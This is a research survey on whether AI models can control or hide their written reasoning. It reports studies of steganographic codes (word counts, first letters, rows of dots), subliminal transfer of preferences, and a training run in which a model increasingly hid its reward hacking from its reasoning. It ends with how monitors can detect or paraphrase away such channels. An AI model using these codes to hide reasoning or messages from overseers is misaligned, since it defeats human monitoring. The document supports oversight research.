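Differences between models also suggest that the loops are not messages. Small models loop more than large ones, but sending a number by repetition requires careful counting, so it should occur mostly in capable models. Small models also loop on competition mathematics, where they have no obvious reason to send a message.

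## How far models can control or omit their written reasoning

A language model must be able to control the form of its text while solving a problem if it is to use a surface statistic, such as repetition or token count, as a code. In early 2026, leading reasoning models could rarely control the form of their chains of thought, even when researchers told them exactly what to change. By September, one model did so in most traces of moderate length. That model was also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning.

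### Instructions about the reasoning itself

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought. The problems include academic questions, software tool use and repairs to real code. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid keywords the problem would normally call for, or add a given word to every sentence. A model that writes only its answer in lowercase fails, because the instruction applies to the reasoning.

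A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that comply with the instructions. The 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. They seem to have understood the instructions, since their traces often included a statement that they were breaking one, and they then kept breaking it.

Chatbots usually comply when a user asks for an answer in lowercase, so the low scores probably reflect something particular to the chain of thought. Developers reward models for following instructions in their answers, but OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. Models may therefore get little practice at controlling their reasoning. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI does not know why control was so low.

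In two families of open models, larger models controlled their written reasoning somewhat better, though the gains tapered off. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them also raised scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that improved control, but they helped little with new kinds of instruction, such as leaving no spaces between words.

Control fell when models reasoned for longer, but some of that fall may have occurred because longer traces contain more chances to slip, even if the rate of slips per sentence stays the same. If one slip were enough to fail a trace, a model that followed the instruction in 99 sentences out of 100 would pass 82 percent of traces with 20 sentences, 37 percent of those with 100, and fewer than 1 percent of those with 500.

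Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. As a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on mathematics, its control score fell by more than a factor of ten. Longer traces could explain part of the drop. The model might also have become worse at following instructions in general, because its training rewarded only mathematics. Testing how well its final answers followed instructions at the same stages of training would show whether the loss was specific to the reasoning.

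### The rise to 61 percent

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, quotes results on control from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The results cover traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Length matters here because short traces are easier to control and Astra tends to write less than its predecessors. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every trace is 1,000 tokens long and slips are independent.

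| Model | Traces that complied | Estimated tokens per slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 550 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 2,000 |

Astra's success rate is 36 times that of GPT-5.5, but on this estimate GPT-5.5 breaks the instruction only about eight times as often as Astra. At its estimated rate, Astra would comply in fewer than 1 percent of 10,000-token traces. The true figure could be higher if Astra ignores the instruction completely in some traces and follows it perfectly in others, because the violations would then be concentrated in traces that fail anyway.

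Control also seems to differ between developers. In forum comments from October 2026, Vincent Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scored higher on CoT-Control than all current models, and that less capable Gemini models also scored higher than OpenAI's. Forum comments are weak evidence, but if they are right, control depends on more than general ability, and the ceiling of 15.4 percent in March depended on which models OpenAI tested.

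### Leaving something out

Avoiding a keyword is a mild form of omission. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested omission more directly. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. The report says recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models under explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

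Training can lead a model to leave things out of its written reasoning without any instruction to do so. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's thoughts. During the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test) became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible thoughts, so the pressure on the thoughts is the most likely cause.

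A model that keeps a word out of its reasoning can omit the information entirely or encode it in a less obvious feature of the text. Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon without mentioning carbon. If it simply leaves the word out, a reader who sees only the reasoning may be unable to identify the missing element. If it used a code, some other feature of the text would vary with the missing element, and a reader who knew the code could identify it as carbon. The AISI test and Google's word counts both measure what disappears from the reasoning, but not whether anything replaces it.

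### Problems solved without written working

A model that leaves its working out of the text must either skip it or do it internally. To see how much models can do internally, AISI researchers gave them mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, while the earlier models tested reached at most about 6 minutes.

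In September, AISI had estimated 30 minutes for Astra but warned that contamination might have made the figure too high. If the training data included the test problems or very similar ones, Astra could have memorized some of the answers.

A second estimate uses a wider range of tasks. The researchers behind *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran Astra on 37 benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles, code and language problems, and allowed no reasoning before the answer. They then fitted a curve to the results, which in effect has the form

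P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as problems get longer. The time horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, and it failed so few long problems that the curve was hard to estimate. A fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

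The figure therefore depends heavily on assumptions about problems nobody gave the model. The curve is also shallow. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon for 80 percent success is only a minute and a half, so Astra is far from reliable on 19-minute problems despite its 19-minute horizon.

The raw scores depend on fewer assumptions and show a clear improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent. Adding counting filler raised Astra's score by up to 12 points. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, Astra scored 55 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent. On Sudoku, the gap was smaller, with Astra at 31 percent and GPT-5.5 at 25 percent. Astra had a new prompt that helped stop it from reasoning in writing, which may account for some of the differences but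 is unlikely to explain the 54-point gap on ARC-AGI-2.

Astra also got every question right on a task requiring up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. Astra evidently performs more sequential steps in the computation behind a single answer than GPT-5.5 does.

### Perplexity, architecture and training

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, looked for the sources of both abilities at successive stages of a model's development. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result is a base model, and the usual measure of how well it predicts is perplexity:

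perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and P is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

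Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. If a model needs 1,000 bits in total to predict a passage, its perplexity is 4 when the passage is split into 500 tokens and 16 when it is split into 250.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower base-model perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that ordinary text often gives a result without the working. To predict the number after "17 times 24 is", a model must already have worked out 408, so better prediction partly means better unwritten calculation. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous draganover compiles further evidence of a strong correlation across models. This correlation can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because models that predict better usually also have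 more parameters and training data.

Some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. One that could is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Unlike filler, this gives the model more sequential steps. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has done little to make the model harder to monitor.

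Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI found the opposite for reinforcement learning in March, using Olmo. Both results can be true, since the effect of reinforcement learning on control probably depends on what it rewards. The Olmo model was small and trained on mathematics alone, while a leading model trains on many kinds of task, some of which may reward careful attention to instructions.

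Wang and colleagues use unwritten reasoning and control as proxies for monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify things such as whether a model's actions will cause harm. They call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that together they point to models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write everything down, and one that can write in lowercase on request may never change its style unasked. OpenAI acknowledges that the March study has the same weakness, since the ideal test would use models that had developed bad goals of their own and had a reason to disguise their reasoning.

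### Less need for a code, more ability to write one

Greater control over written reasoning strengthens the case for expecting a code, while better unwritten reasoning weakens it by making a code less necessary. If a model can internally do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes, it has no need to hide the working in its text, and a monitor who searches the text for a hidden pattern will find none. Reading the model's internal states, as Brauer and colleagues did at the dots, would be more useful.

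Better control over written reasoning makes a code more feasible, but CoT-Control doesn't test for one. Its instructions are fixed in advance, so a model that obeys "use only lowercase" writes in lowercase whatever the problem is. To use case as a code, the model would have to vary it with the message.

The scores can still be used to estimate roughly how much information a trace could carry. Suppose a model tries to write a trace in lowercase to mean yes and normally to mean no, both answers are equally common, and a reader notices only perfect compliance. Each trace would carry 0.08 bits at a success rate of 15.4 percent and 0.40 bits at 60.9 percent. These estimates are low because a code can survive many slips, unlike an omission, which a single slip can ruin. A trace with nine in ten sentences in lowercase would fail the test but still convey the message.

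Reasoning step by step in code would be much harder than sending a yes or a no. A model would need to do it only for problems it can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and those tend to require long traces, where control is weakest. OpenAI had seen no evidence of such reasoning in Astra when it released the model. But a short signal needs only a few bits and could fit into a trace short enough for Astra to control more often than not.

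## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a classic puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape while a warden reads all their letters. A letter in cipher would make the warden suspicious, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in a letter about something else.

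Researchers distinguish three abilities that a language model might have. Suppose the task is to add 2, 3 and 4 one at a time, which gives running totals of 2, 5 and 9. In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies the totals and the model only has to hide them in ordinary text, such as a paragraph about gardening. In encoded reasoning, the model works out the totals itself and writes them in a form people can't read, without trying to make the text look ordinary. In steganographic reasoning, the model hides each total in the gardening paragraph as it works it out, and uses that hidden total to calculate the next.

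*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared the three and found that models learn the first two easily and the third only with difficulty. As in nearly all research on the subject, the researchers instructed or specially trained their models to do these things. Such experiments show what a model can do, which may be very different from what it does without such instructions or training. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

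### A number in the length of a sentence

Two people could hide a number in a sentence by agreeing that its word count is the message, so that "The bakery on the corner opens early" stands for 7. If sentences may have anywhere from 5 to 20 words, there are 16 possible lengths and each sentence can carry 4 bits. A ten-sentence paragraph can then carry 40 bits, enough for a 12-digit number. That is about a third of a bit per word, compared with 16.6 bits for a freely chosen token. If the count may be off by one in either direction, the lengths used must be at least three words apart, which leaves six of them and reduces the capacity to 2.6 bits per sentence. Yan and colleagues describe low capacity as a general weakness of methods that alter an existing text, for example in its spacing or punctuation.

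Counting the words in each sentence turns any text into a list of numbers. The list is evidence of a message only if it matches something the reader knew beforehand. If 16 sentence lengths were equally common, three given numbers would match by chance once in 4,096 attempts, but a reader who tries many rules on many texts will soon find a match.

To reason in such a code, the model would have to count the words in its last sentence, add the next number, and write a sensible sentence with exactly that many words.

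### Passing on a known message

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) described models' ability to hide messages as rudimentary, though explicit guidance about the method improved it considerably. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models on a counting task. Each model received an evenly spaced sequence, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, and a table that assigned a letter to each digit. It had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before breakfast, and begin each sentence with the letter for the next digit. Each sentence therefore carried log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

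Many models scored close to zero at every length. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall:

| Digits to encode | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

When every number had a single digit, Opus 4.5 got all the eight-digit sequences right. Karpov concludes that models can handle single digits but struggle to combine them into longer numbers. However, only three rising sequences of eight evenly spaced digits exist (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9), so the perfect score covers few different messages. There are twelve such sequences of four digits, which may be why the model did worse on those, at 77 percent.

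Models were much worse at using the number of spaces as a code. Karpov asked five models to write digits as patterns of single and double spaces. None scored above 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 when the code used the first letters of sentences instead.

One model did use a code based on word length. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three smaller commercial models short messages to hide in ordinary answers. One of their six rules required the message to be written in binary but didn't specify how the zeros and ones should appear in the text. In 158 of the 1,200 answers written under this rule, the zeros and ones matched words with even and odd numbers of letters. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 153 of these. The code hides one bit per word, so each letter of the message takes eight words.

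Tailor and colleagues found some of their decoding methods by studying the answers, so some matches could have been accidental. To check, they applied the methods to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches. The models were told to hide something, so the experiment isn't evidence that models do this spontaneously, but Gemini used word lengths without being told to.

Hidden messages also have to be decoded, and models differed widely in how well they did this. Gemini recovered 157 of the 158 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Much of the difficulty was in knowing where to look. In a separate test on 72 of Gemini's texts, which used six different patterns, Haiku decoded 5 on its own and 57 when given instructions for extracting the hidden symbols.

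Tailor and colleagues also edited texts to change their hidden messages. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so its answer depended on the text. When they changed only one character, it returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in four. In one example, they changed "me" to "ne" and Gemini still returned "me". Gemini may have corrected what looked like a spelling mistake.

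### Solving one problem while writing about another

Copying given numbers into a text requires no arithmetic, so Karpov also tested whether models could reason in hidden text. Five models were tested on five datasets, which covered the counting task, arithmetic, long sums, equations and mazes. The difficulty varied by model, and Karpov kept only problems that the model had solved when it wrote out its reasoning but failed when it answered immediately. Each model then had to answer an unrelated question while hiding its reasoning in the first letters of its sentences. For comparison, it also tried the same problems after writing 400 dots.

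The table shows how many problems each model solved with only one of the two methods. A hidden solution counted only if the model had not also worked through the problem openly.

| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

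Dots did better in every case, though for the two GPT models the difference could be due to chance. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 18 about one time in eight.

The result for Opus 4.6 is suspiciously large. It solved at least 128 of its 150 problems with dots, whereas filler gave Opus 4.5 only modest gains in Greenblatt's tests. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 often wrote real reasoning instead of filler, and Opus 4.6 may have done the same here. Karpov also lists refusals among the common reasons for failure, and a model that won't attempt the task scores as badly as one that can't do it. The comparison still shows that instructions alone produced no useful hidden reasoning, but it's weaker evidence about what the Claude models could do if they tried.

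Schulz and colleagues went further by training models for the task. They used very simple hidden problems, such as tracking whether a running total is odd or even, or following a ball under five shuffled cups. While answering an ordinary question, the model had to record each intermediate result of the hidden problem in the surface form of its answer, for example in the number of spaces between words. The researchers switched off the separate chain of thought so that a failure couldn't be explained by the model's weak control over it.

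Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models instructions and worked examples. Using codes that work with any text, several models accurately passed on values they were given. When they had to calculate the values themselves, the first few were right and the rest were no better than guesses. The researchers think the models worked out those first values internally and then copied them into the text, which would be only messaging, not steganographic reasoning. On the cup problem, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, but GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning.

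Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in Qwen3.6 35B, an open model. Qwen learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69 percent of the values correctly on a five-step problem where guessing would get 50 percent right. A model that knew the first two values and guessed the other three would get 70 percent. Letting Qwen design its own code didn't help.

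Training on correct examples worked better, because the model no longer had to discover the method by trial and error. The next table gives the number of training steps that six models needed to record 95 percent of the values correctly. The hidden problem was to keep a running total and give its remainder when divided by 3.

| Model | Messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
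| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

All six learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the gap persists in larger models, since Inkling, by far the largest, never learned steganographic reasoning. But Inkling might have needed more training. They stopped after twice the steps it had needed for messaging, while Inkling-Small needed 2.7 times as many steps for steganographic reasoning as for messaging.

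Success can also come suddenly. Qwen didn't get a single full sequence right until step 4,300. Its accuracy stayed below 10 percent until about step 9,500, then passed 90 percent within roughly 900 more steps. A test halfway through training would have shown little sign of the later success.

The researchers' explanation is that steganographic reasoning requires the model to do too much at once. To write the next piece of text, it must read the last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue an answer about something else. Encoded reasoning doesn't involve writing an unrelated answer, and sending a hidden message requires no calculation. This explanation is a hypothesis that their experiments were not designed to test.

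### Answers full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the visible task was to pack a bag with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try many random combinations and pick the best one. Because the combinations were supposed to be arbitrary, the model could use them to record hidden values without making its answer worse.

Of the nine models, only GPT-5.5 could do this from instructions and examples alone. It tracked a hidden value through 24 changes and gave the right final answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately. Qwen3.6 35B learned a nine-step version within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

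In another run, Schulz and colleagues described the code in the prompt but rewarded only correct final answers and natural-looking text. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing in 40 steps. By step 30, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters always answered correctly, and it also recorded the intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for it. This is the closest the study comes to spontaneous use, but the model was still given the code and told to use it.

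The researchers tested whether models relied on their hidden records by changing one recorded value and letting the model continue. In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on the packing task, 84 and 71 percent of the later values were consistent with the error. Qwen3.6 35B, after its training on running totals, carried the error forward in only 2.5 percent of later values when the researchers changed the first value, but in 80 to 95 percent when they changed one in the second half. It could apparently recalculate the first few values internally but needed the values it had hidden in the text for the rest.

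### An apparent success for word counts

One earlier result seemed to show a model encoding its reasoning in the number of words in its sentences. Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 got 75.5 percent of answers right on a tracking problem when told to use such a code, and 72.1 percent without that instruction. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability.

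The instructions for the word-count code also explained the problem more clearly than the comparison prompt did. When the comparison prompt included the same explanation but didn't ask for any code, the word-count instructions gave no advantage in any of the seven models.

Two models kept an advantage of about four to five points when using a code based on first letters, but decoding their text recovered the right values no more often than chance. Longer answers weren't more accurate, which counts against the idea that the models used the text as a workspace. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to follow the code makes a model work through the problem step by step, even if it never encodes anything.

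### When training penalises a word

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) found that models penalized for particular wording may substitute other wording while still solving the task in the same way. The researchers call this steganography. By Schulz and colleagues' definitions, it is at most encoded reasoning, because the text isn't disguised as being about something else.

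A code that replaces one word with another doesn't use counts to carry meaning. If a family says "stroll" instead of "walk" so that the dog won't get excited, saying "stroll" twice doesn't mean a longer walk. The new word appears as often as the old one would have, and the length of the text barely changes.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

A text can also influence a model when nobody has put a message in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can acquire another's preferences from lists of numbers, which they call subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the method and repeated it:

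1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, which trained on numbers from a model without the prompt.

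The effect can be very large, but it varies by preference and model. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect for any preference. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect for misaligned behaviour, and with computer code or reasoning text in place of numbers.

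The teacher is usually prompted to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal, which could count as an instruction to express its preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained the preference into their teachers without such a prompt, and it still passed to the students.

They also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. They measured how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then used a program to draw new numbers at random with the same frequencies. The random lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. In Pythia, then, the frequency of each number transmits much of the preference.

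Such a difference can be almost impossible to see in any one list. Suppose a number makes up 0.2 percent of the teacher's output instead of the usual 0.1 percent. It would appear in about 2 percent of ten-number lists instead of 1 percent, but over 10,000 lists it would appear about 200 times instead of 100. This may help explain a result from van der Weijden and colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored only 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

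Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explain that the two copies start with the same weights, so the changes that make the student write the teacher's numbers also tend to make it resemble the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specifically that the teacher's prompt acts like a direction added to the residual stream, and that the student learns to reproduce that direction. In the paper's tests, these directions helped predict a model's own numbers more reliably than another model's.

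Tang and colleagues found that a shared origin matters a great deal but isn't necessary, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues had concluded. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, 19 percent of students beat every control, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The effect also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, but was again usually small.

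Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. LoRA is a form of training that takes less computation because it leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats 3 percent of the time with full training and 87 percent with the smallest LoRA adjustment. With far more lists, however, the preference also appeared under full training, and Tang and colleagues observed it there too, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too strong.

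The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt, 13 percent with an empty prompt, and 0.9 percent under a prompt that called it Qwen. Before training, the figure was 8.9 percent. A developer who tested the student under only one prompt could easily miss the preference.

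## How a monitor can test for a hidden channel

A monitor examining a deployed model can pick one feature of the text and one piece of information, then test whether the two are linked and whether the model uses the link. Researchers who planted messages in their own experiments could check whether the messages got through because they knew what the messages were. The monitor doesn't know whether there is a message, what it would be about, or which feature would carry it.

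### A test in four steps

1. Choose a statistic and a variable in advance, such as run length and a number that the model has to remember.
2. Measure how well the statistic predicts the variable on texts that played no part in the choice.
3. Rule out difficulty and topic as explanations. The best way is to assign the variable at random, and the next best is to compare answers to the same question.
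4. Change only the statistic, leave the words alone, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

A by-product can pass the first three steps, so the edit is what identifies a code.

### Rows of dots and a locker number

Suppose an agent works in two sessions. In the first, it learns which of eight lockers holds a tool, does some unrelated work and writes a handover note. A filter deletes all digits and number words from the note. In the second session, the agent sees only the note and has to choose a locker. Over many runs, it picks the right one far more often than one time in eight, and the notes contain rows of dots of varying length.

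The experimenters assign lockers at random, so the locker number amounts to 3 bits. They then collect 400 new notes. In 70 percent of them, the number of dots equals the locker number, and in the rest it is equally likely to be any of the other seven. The mutual information is

I = 3 + 0.7 · log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 · log₂ (0.3/7) ≈ 1.28 bits

An estimate from 400 notes would average about 0.09 bits even if dots and lockers were unrelated, because chance makes some of the 64 combinations more common than others. A monitor can find out how large an estimate chance can produce by shuffling the locker numbers among the notes many times and recomputing the estimate after each shuffle. An estimate of 1.28 bits would be far above anything the shuffles produced.

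Random assignment matters because, in a real warehouse, the higher lockers might hold tools for longer jobs. Longer jobs would lead to longer notes with more dots, so the dots would predict the locker number without encoding it. Assigning lockers at random rules out this explanation, so the locker number must be affecting the dots. The effect could still be accidental, since a model that has just read "6" may be slightly more likely to write six of something.

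The experimenters therefore take 200 notes, change each row of dots to a different length, and start the second session from the edited note. They change the whole row at once, since replacing one symbol at a time can miss repeated information, as it could in the signalling games. The results could point in three directions:

| The agent's choice after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The locker that matches the new row | The dots are a code |
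| The original locker | Something else in the note gives the number |
| No clear pattern | The edit disturbed the agent or damaged another code |

An agent choosing at random would match the new row about 25 times in 200, so 50 matches would be strong evidence. A change of answer alone would be much weaker evidence. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports in its section headings that models are mostly robust but "not style-invariant", so a change in form can affect a model even if it carries no message.

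It is also hard to change only one statistic. Adding three dots makes the note three tokens longer, and the agent might be using total length. Deleting three unimportant words from half of the edited notes would restore their original length. If the agent follows the dots in both halves, total length isn't the code.

If the test finds nothing, that result applies only to dots. The agent could still be using the first letters of its sentences.

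### Why most alarms would be false

When a monitor scans individual texts, most of its alarms may be false because coded texts are probably very rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a code, and a detector catches 90 percent of coded texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a million texts, it would flag 90 of the 100 coded texts and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, would be real.

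For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary text in 11,000. A second detector with the same error rates, applied to the flagged texts, would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But detectors that analyze the same text tend to make the same mistakes, because an unusual text such as a recipe or a table of figures can trigger both. An editing test uses different evidence, and although it is impractical to run on a million texts, a monitor could run it on the flagged ones.

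Showing that a model uses a code is easier than finding the particular texts that contain it. A single handover note is weak evidence, since a row of six dots matches locker 6 by chance one time in eight, but four hundred notes together leave almost no doubt about whether the model is using a code.

Testing many statistics also produces false alarms. If a monitor tests 200 statistics that have nothing to do with the variable, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it will accept about ten. If the statistics are independent, the chance of accepting none is about one in 28,500. If the monitor retests those ten on new texts at the same threshold, an average of 0.5 will pass again. The monitor can instead divide the 5 percent threshold by 200 from the start, accepting only results that chance would produce less than once in 4,000 tests. This avoids the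 need to collect new texts but will miss weak codes.

### Rewriting the text

A monitor can also paraphrase the text instead of searching it for a code. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a code is unlikely to survive. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information remains after paraphrasing.

They first showed that a model can learn to benefit from encoded reasoning. They trained copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in agreement with the user. The user gave a birth year and mentioned liking or disliking the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year to infer the user's side. Copies that answered directly agreed with the user 54 percent of the time. Other copies learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, one for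 each election from 1952 to 2020, and agreed with the user about 80 percent of the time.

A random opening sentence gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from the choice of sentence, not the extra tokens. A choice among 18 sentences carries log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits. Although the code was simple and the models had 2,000 examples to learn it from, two of the six training runs didn't learn to use it accurately.

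To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt used hiding methods that they had built themselves, on the assumption that these would be at least as good as anything a model would develop. A model wrote an answer that contained a random message, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers all of it in a share f of attempts, the estimate of the information that gets through is

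C = n − f · log₂ (1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂ ( (2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f) )

For example, the formula gives 1.2 bits for a 30-bit message that the decoder recovers 5 percent of the time. It underestimates the true figure because it counts a partly recovered message as a total loss, but two other estimates gave similar results.

Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. A kilobyte is roughly 170 words, and 3 bits can distinguish eight possibilities, so an answer of that length could not reliably identify one of the 18 elections. Today's reasoning traces could carry more because they are longer. At about four characters per token, a trace of 30,000 tokens is 120 kilobytes and could carry 360 bits at the same rate, though the model could use only a few of them at any point.

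The low figure depends on several conditions. The paraphraser has to be too weak to detect the code and copy it. It also works better if it is given the question and keeps only the relevant content. A separate check has to penalise answers that look suspicious, such as those with invented acronyms.

Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to mathematics problems, but scores on general requests fell by 8 percent. At 2023 prices and speeds, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 added 5 percent to the cost and 50 percent to the waiting time. Some texts are hard to paraphrase. A weak model can't determine whether two steps of a program can be swapped safely, and it can't replace a large prime number with another that works. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that researchers have since developed codes that survive paraphrasing, so a paraphrased text can still contain a message.

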